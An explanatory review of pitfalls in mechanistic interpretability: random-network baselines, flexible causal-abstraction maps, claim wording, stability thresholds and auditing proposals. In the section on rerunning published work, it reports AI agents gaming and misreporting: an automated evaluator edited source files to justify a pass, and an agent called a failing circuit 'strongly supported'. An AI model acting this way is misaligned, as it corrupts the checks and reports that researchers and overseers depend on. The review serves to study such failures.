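In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons. Without this correction, an analysis that tests 10,000 points, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false positive, will find about ten active points even when there is no brain activity.

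Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem. (Portet and Peyrard, Méloux's co-authors on the resampling study, also worked on this paper.) The team gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 film reviews and averaged its activations over each review. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted sentiment better than chance.

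A random network has learned nothing about films, but it still turns different words into different activations, and a classifier can learn that some of those activations tend to come from positive reviews. The result would be misleading only if someone took it as evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

Interventions can also produce misleading results in untrained networks. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a strong effect in an MLP with random weights. Exhaustive searches by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found several incompatible explanations even for random networks.

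### A test against random networks

Méloux and colleagues propose a test that repeats the whole analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and compares the scores:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 2 of 99 random copies match the trained network's score, p is 3/100, or 0.03. The score can be any measure of how well an explanation fits, such as a classifier's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.

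Each experiment applied the test to classifiers, using 20 randomised copies of the model. For sentiment, classifiers on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies, and by much less than the usual comparison with guessing would suggest. The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, using copies that kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above. The final layers clearly beat this baseline, so the model had learned something about location beyond what the embeddings contained.

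The weights to randomise therefore depend on the claim being tested. Randomising all of them tests whether training mattered at all, and randomising all but the embeddings tests what the later layers add.

Twenty copies are too few to correct for testing 12 layers. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes the usual 5% threshold only if it beats every copy. A simple correction would lower the threshold to about 0.004, which requires at least 239 copies. Without a correction, the test could produce false positives, as in the salmon study.

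The test is also difficult to apply to circuits because a random network can't do the task, so the gap between its scores on clean and corrupted prompts is close to zero. Faithfulness would be erratic because that gap is its denominator. Using the raw difference between the circuit's score and the model's avoids this problem, but a circuit can easily match a random network if neither does anything useful.

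Méloux and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues' *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) with anticipating the idea for circuits. A related control compares a circuit with random edges from the same trained model, as Mueller and colleagues did and as Mahale did for the statements drawn from circuits. This checks whether the choice of edges matters, but not whether the search would have produced an equally convincing circuit in a network that had learned nothing.

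### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Random networks are an especially serious problem for methods like DAS if researchers drop the requirement that variables lie along linear directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm that gives the same outputs on ordinary inputs. The theorem therefore concerns how the network gets its answers. Its two main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations (input-injectivity) and that some activation can produce each possible output (output-surjectivity).

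Under these assumptions, a map could make a patch succeed by doing the computation itself. In the equality task that Geiger and colleagues used for DAS, the hypothesised variable is whether w = x. Because every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can recover the whole input from the activation, compare w with x, and write the result into a separate coordinate. After the experimenter swaps that coordinate, the map only has to return an activation from which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts, so the patch succeeds every time.

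Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. They repeated the original DAS experiments with more powerful maps and reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in networks with random weights. With ordinary DAS, the first layer was easier to align than later ones, but this difference disappeared with the more powerful maps. On the indirect object task, they reached 100% in randomly initialised language models. They could also align the smallest trained Pythia models with the algorithm, although those models can't do the task.

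Restricting the map to linear functions prevents the problem in the theorem. But growing evidence suggests that models store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. The complexity a map needs may still be informative. Simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as training progressed, which suggests that training had made the variables easier to read.

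A linear restriction doesn't remove every spurious result either, since the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in a random MLP was linear.

The main reply is to test a learned map on new cases, as Potts recommends for DAS. He reports that he and his colleagues have compared DAS with random baselines since their earliest work on it, and that the structure it finds in random networks does not generalise meaningfully. Testing on new cases is a good defence against a map that has memorised its training examples, but, as Potts points out, it is impossible if the training set already contains every relevant case.

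Potts also concedes that a hard generalisation test would not overcome the result of Sutter and colleagues. In the equality task, for example, a map that has learned to compare w with x will also do so correctly for new objects, so it would pass the test without revealing anything about the network. Running the same map on random networks could expose this problem, if the map generalised just as well there.

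### Two explanations can both beat a random network

A method that passes both controls can still return just one of several possible explanations. For example, in the invented network with four hidden units, which detects whether two inputs differ, the circuit with units 1 and 2 and the circuit with units 3 and 4 both perform perfectly. Both would easily beat circuits from random networks, so that comparison gives no reason to prefer either.

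Méloux and colleagues call eliminating dead salmons "a very low bar" for this reason. They trace the deeper problem to questions that the evidence can't settle. The effect of patching a component has a single correct value, but it doesn't establish that the mechanism resides in that component if another could do the same job. They propose that researchers specify which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. A question is then well posed only if a single explanation has the lowest error.

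In the four-unit network, both small circuits give the right answer on every input, so that criterion alone can't distinguish them. Also requiring them to predict the effect of removing a pair of units rules out both, as the completeness test did, and favours an account that includes both pairs.

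## Proposed rules for stating, reporting and checking claims

Tests on known circuits and random networks can expose a bad method, but they can't stop researchers from overstating what a good method has shown or publishing only one of many analyses. To address these problems, several groups have proposed rules for how to word claims, which numbers to report with them, and who should check the work after publication. Most of the proposals date from 2026, and there is little evidence yet on whether they would make results more reliable.

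### Matching claims to evidence

After patching an attention head and seeing the output change, researchers often write that the head "encodes" something or belongs to "the circuit" for a task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such wording can be stronger than the evidence from patching supports. They sort claims into three levels, taken from Judea Pearl's work on causation, and illustrate them with refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request.

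| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Interventional | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
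| Counterfactual | Would a change have made the model refuse this prompt, which it answered? | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher level. Patching normally measures an average effect over a set of prompts, which is interventional evidence, so it can't establish that a component is necessary or that no other component could do the same job. Joshi and colleagues see the advice to run both noising and denoising as a practical step towards closing this gap.

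Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. For roughly half of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supports. Joshi and colleagues assigned levels to common verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use more loosely, and they do not conclude that half of the findings are unreliable.

The boundary between the top two levels is also less clear for neural networks than for people. An experimenter can run the same prompt twice and change one activation the second time, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Méloux and colleagues note that the effect of a component can be computed exactly for a fixed prompt and a fixed corruption. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too strong when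 the prompt and corruption are both fixed. Claims such as "the model needed this head" are harder to check because they omit what replaces the head's output and whether later components may respond. If the head is a name mover with a backup, whether the model needed it depends on both of these details.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position* (a different paper, despite the shared title), borrow a rule from econometrics. Economists who claim that one thing causes another are expected to state the assumptions under which their data would show it. Lin and Liu want the same from interpretability papers:

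1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if a key assumption were false.

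They list three assumptions for activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. A large patching effect doesn't test the second assumption, because the effect could come from the dormant pathway.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed the assumptions in part, and four did not state them. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without explaining why the score would identify the cause, and three more did so in part. The two that kept the score separate from the causal claim were both critiques of existing methods.

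Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. At least one code looks harsh. They record "Interpretability in the Wild" as having no test that could have counted against its claim, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would expose gaps in their circuit and published the large gaps they found. This search tested the assumption that the circuit is complete, although they did not label it as a test.

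A follow-up with 30 papers and two coders also found no dedicated sections, but it adds little evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. They could not have found a section in the main text. They also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed assumptions at all (κ = 0.26).

### A threshold for stable circuits

Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating a circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts and calling the circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index between pairs of the resulting circuits is above 0.8. Researchers could still publish a circuit that doesn't meet this threshold, but they should warn readers that its structure may be unreliable. Méloux and colleagues call the threshold tentative and say a principled one would need wider discussion.

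Large enough circuits can pass this threshold by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 90% of a model's edges will share about 81% of all edges and together cover about 99%, which gives an index of 0.82. Researchers should therefore report the index with the circuit's size and error. Méloux and colleagues do ask researchers to report how much the error varies between resamples.

They also recommend varying the intervention's strength. When they corrupted GPT-2 small's prompts with different amounts of noise, the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. A study that used only one noise level would not show whether its circuit depended on that level.

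### Reporting unnatural activations

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues advise reporting divergence and testing in several contexts, but don't set a maximum distance. They note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15, which could move the model far from its normal states.

A paper that reports the distance between patched and natural activations should also report the distance between two samples of natural activations. A patched-to-natural distance of 2 is unremarkable if the natural samples are 1.9 apart, but very large if they are 0.1 apart.

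### Mahale's filing criterion

Mahale proposes a pass mark for statements that companies might file under the EU AI Act. The company would declare every set of analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, then run them all as Mahale did. The evidence passes if

π\* = specifications that give the most common statement / specifications that give any statement ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. On the indirect object task, 3,107 of the 7,561 specifications that produced a circuit gave the most common statement, so π\* = 0.411. The most lenient tolerance that Mahale considers is α = 0.20, which requires 0.80, or 6,049 specifications. The evidence falls short by 2,942. Even the simplest version of the statement, which has only two possible forms, reaches just 0.729.

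The 80% pass mark is less strict than it sounds, because if 80% of specifications give the same statement and the rest give others, two specifications chosen at random will still disagree 32% to 36% of the time. Mahale's analysis plan used 20% disagreement as the threshold for calling the statements unstable. At least 89% of specifications would have to agree to bring the disagreement rate below that threshold.

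The result also depends heavily on what the company declares. A company that declared only circuits with 5,000 or more edges would score a perfect 1, but so would random circuits of that size. Counting the 8,279 specifications that produced no circuit as failures would lower π\* from 0.411 to 0.196. Mahale requires companies to report discarded specifications and break down the pooled results, which would help a regulator notice such problems. Companies should also have to compare their circuits with random ones, because agreement that would arise by chance alone is not evidence about the model.

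### Rerunning published work

A regulator or reviewer can apply these rules only if the experiment runs. Bai and colleagues tested an automated evaluator on 30 projects. It consists of AI agents that read a project's code, rerun it and test its findings on new cases. In 20 of the projects, the research was also done by AI agents, which tried to repeat established results in half of these and investigated open questions in the other half.

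The evaluator found reproducibility failures in over 90% of the projects and coherence failures, such as conclusions the results did not support, in 80%. One agent claimed its results "strongly supported" a circuit for indirect objects, although the circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the model's. All 20 AI-produced projects and four of the ten human ones lacked error bars or significance tests for their main results, which was the most common coherence failure.

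The scoring rule probably inflates these rates, because the evaluator assessed each project three times and a failure in any run counted. Suppose each flawless project has ten items to check, and each run wrongly fails each item 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, 45% of flawless projects will receive at least one failure. The true error rate is unknown, and errors in repeated runs are unlikely to be fully independent, but the share of projects with any failure is very sensitive to occasional evaluator errors.

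The evaluator still found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified, and 51 that they had missed. It took about an hour on a human-written project, while the experts took 3.35 hours. Versions that could not run code agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the full system. However, the experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them assessed each project.

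The evaluator also needs supervision. In some early runs, it violated its instructions by editing the source files to justify a pass. Bai and colleagues made the prompts stricter and restricted file access, which mostly solved the problem.

Rerunning code can't settle most disagreements between intervention methods. For example, rerunning the code for ROME, one of the ten human-written projects, can confirm the peak that causal tracing finds with noise, but it can't show whether replacing the subject would produce the same peak.

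### Two explanations of one kind of network

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for review to continue after publication. Its main example is a disagreement between two peer-reviewed papers about small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. In one such task, the network is given two shuffles of five cards and must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both.

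Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in 2023 that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues described a different algorithm, in which neurons sort the shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that put a particular card on top. In 2025, Wilson Wu and colleagues gave a fuller description that brought the two accounts closer together. They also used it to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network, and could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Lan and colleagues conclude that both original papers were partly correct, but that differences in their methods had made them impossible to compare.

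The case is good evidence that peer review can accept two conflicting explanations. It is weaker evidence that a new reviewing system is needed, because an ordinary paper resolved the conflict by giving a better account of the networks. Common guidelines might have made the first two papers easier to compare, but they would not have revealed the structure that both had missed.

### Continuous public review

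Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results that don't fit into a paper. Much of this information is now scattered across forums, chat servers and social media, where newcomers may never find it. Contributors would build a public record of their reviews, which might give them a career reason to do work that journals rarely reward. Users would also propose and debate guidelines, which professional auditors could then draw on.

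The platform would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If someone refuted an assumption, everyone following the claim would receive a warning. For example, researchers once cited the success of ROME's edits as evidence that GPT-2 stores facts in its middle MLPs. When Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing barely predicted where edits would work, the platform could have marked that support as doubtful while leaving the tracing evidence in place.

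Other fields already have shared standards. Biologists, for example, have had a minimum standard since 2001 for reporting microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. But Lan and colleagues have not yet gathered users for their platform, which would be of little value without active ones.

### Costs and objections

These proposals differ greatly in how much computation they need. Resampling the prompts takes little if researchers reuse saved scores. Mahale's criterion takes much more, since changing the search method or the ablation means computing new scores. The study needed 1,320 searches on GPT-2 small, and a company would have to repeat them on a far larger model. Stating assumptions takes almost no computation, but Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections listing them could turn into boilerplate.

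Standardising the method would reduce the number of analyses, but it is hard to know what to standardise. In Mahale's study, the combination of ablation and corrupted prompt explained 79% of the variation in circuit size, yet fixing the ablation barely reduced disagreement between statements. Fixing the metric helped most, but most pairs of statements still disagreed.

A shared method can also lead every study that uses it to the same error. If the field had adopted Gaussian noise as its standard corruption method in 2022, later studies of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts would probably have agreed on a clear peak in the middle layers. This agreement would have hidden how much the peak depended on the noise. For this reason, Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. They also say that nobody should rely on an auditing system until researchers have tested it in practice.

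Some researchers think that even flexible standards could come too early. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that interpretability researchers are still working out their goals, and so need room to explore without benchmarks, fixed metrics or entrenched rules about what counts as a result. Christopher Potts is sympathetic but wary, having begun his career in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's Minimalism has remained a "program" for more than 30 years without becoming a theory.

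Potts thinks that a lack of benchmarks makes it harder for new ideas to get noticed. People will pay attention to an unfashionable method if it does well on a benchmark, but without one, popular groups get the attention whatever they do. He accepts that benchmarks can also encourage people to keep refining old ideas, but points out that he and his colleagues built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, so a field could replace its benchmarks whenever its questions changed.

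Olah and Jermyn's objection is more convincing against setting a pass mark than against reporting the index. A threshold of 0.8 could discourage work on behaviours that have no stable circuit, or push researchers towards circuits large enough to pass. Reporting the index without a threshold would not prevent exploratory work.

Another objection is that explanations don't need to meet causal standards if they are useful. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge their progress by performance on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success is informative only if it carries over to the situation that matters, citing probes built on SAEs that failed when the data changed. Testing a tool directly may be enough for a low-stakes application, but it is important to know why the tool works when making a safety claim about situations that nobody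 can test in advance.

### A full report on one attention head

The rules are easier to judge when applied to a small claim. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is one of the three heads that copy the right name in the indirect object task. A researcher might claim that restoring this head's clean output increases the model's preference for the right name much more than restoring an average head's does. A full report of this claim would contain the following.

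| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | On these prompts, restoring head 9.9 raises the logit difference by at least two standard deviations more than restoring the average head. This is an interventional claim about an average effect. |
| Limits | The result does not show that the model needs the head, or that the head copies names in other tasks. |
| Intervention | The prompts, the word that changes, the token positions, and the results of both denoising and noising |
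| Assumptions | The patch does not work through a normally dormant pathway, and the logit difference captures the preference for the right name. |
| Evidence against the assumptions | The effect disappears when later neurons stay within their natural ranges, or comes only from a fall in the wrong name's logit. |
| Effect | The average, its uncertainty, the spread across prompts and the worst cases |
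| Stability | The share of at least 100 resamples in which the head still stands out |
| Divergence | The distance between patched and natural activations in later layers, beside the distance between two natural samples, and results from other sentence templates |
| Other analyses | Every corruption and metric tried, including those that missed the head |
| Controls | The same test on networks with random weights and on a model with a known circuit |
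| Materials | Code, software versions, prompts and the score for each prompt, so that someone else can rerun the experiment |

The stability entry replaces the Jaccard index, which compares whole circuits and is of little use for a single head. The effect entry needs both the uncertainty of the average and the spread of effects across prompts. Suppose that restoring the head raises the logit difference by 0.50 on average across 500 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.50. The average is precise, with a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.54. But if the effects are roughly normally distributed, restoring the head lowers the logit difference on about 16% of prompts.

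Noising may have a much smaller effect than denoising because the backup heads can take over. A weak noising result would be compatible with the claim about restoring head 9.9, but it would be evidence against the claim that the model needs the head.

For the other analyses, the researcher could start with the six combinations of corruption and metric that Zhang and Nanda tried on the second mention of the repeated name. Head 9.9 stood out in four of them, so π\* = 4/6 = 0.67, which is below even Mahale's most lenient requirement of 0.80. The two combinations in which it did not stand out both used noise, one with probability and the other with KL divergence.

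If the claim covers only word replacement, the head stands out in all three combinations and π\* rises to 1. Zhang and Nanda found that noise disturbs where the name-copying heads attend, which is a good reason for this restriction. But the researcher would be choosing it after seeing which analyses failed. The researcher should therefore report both figures, explain why the claim excludes noise, and test the narrower claim on new prompts with the restriction fixed in advance.
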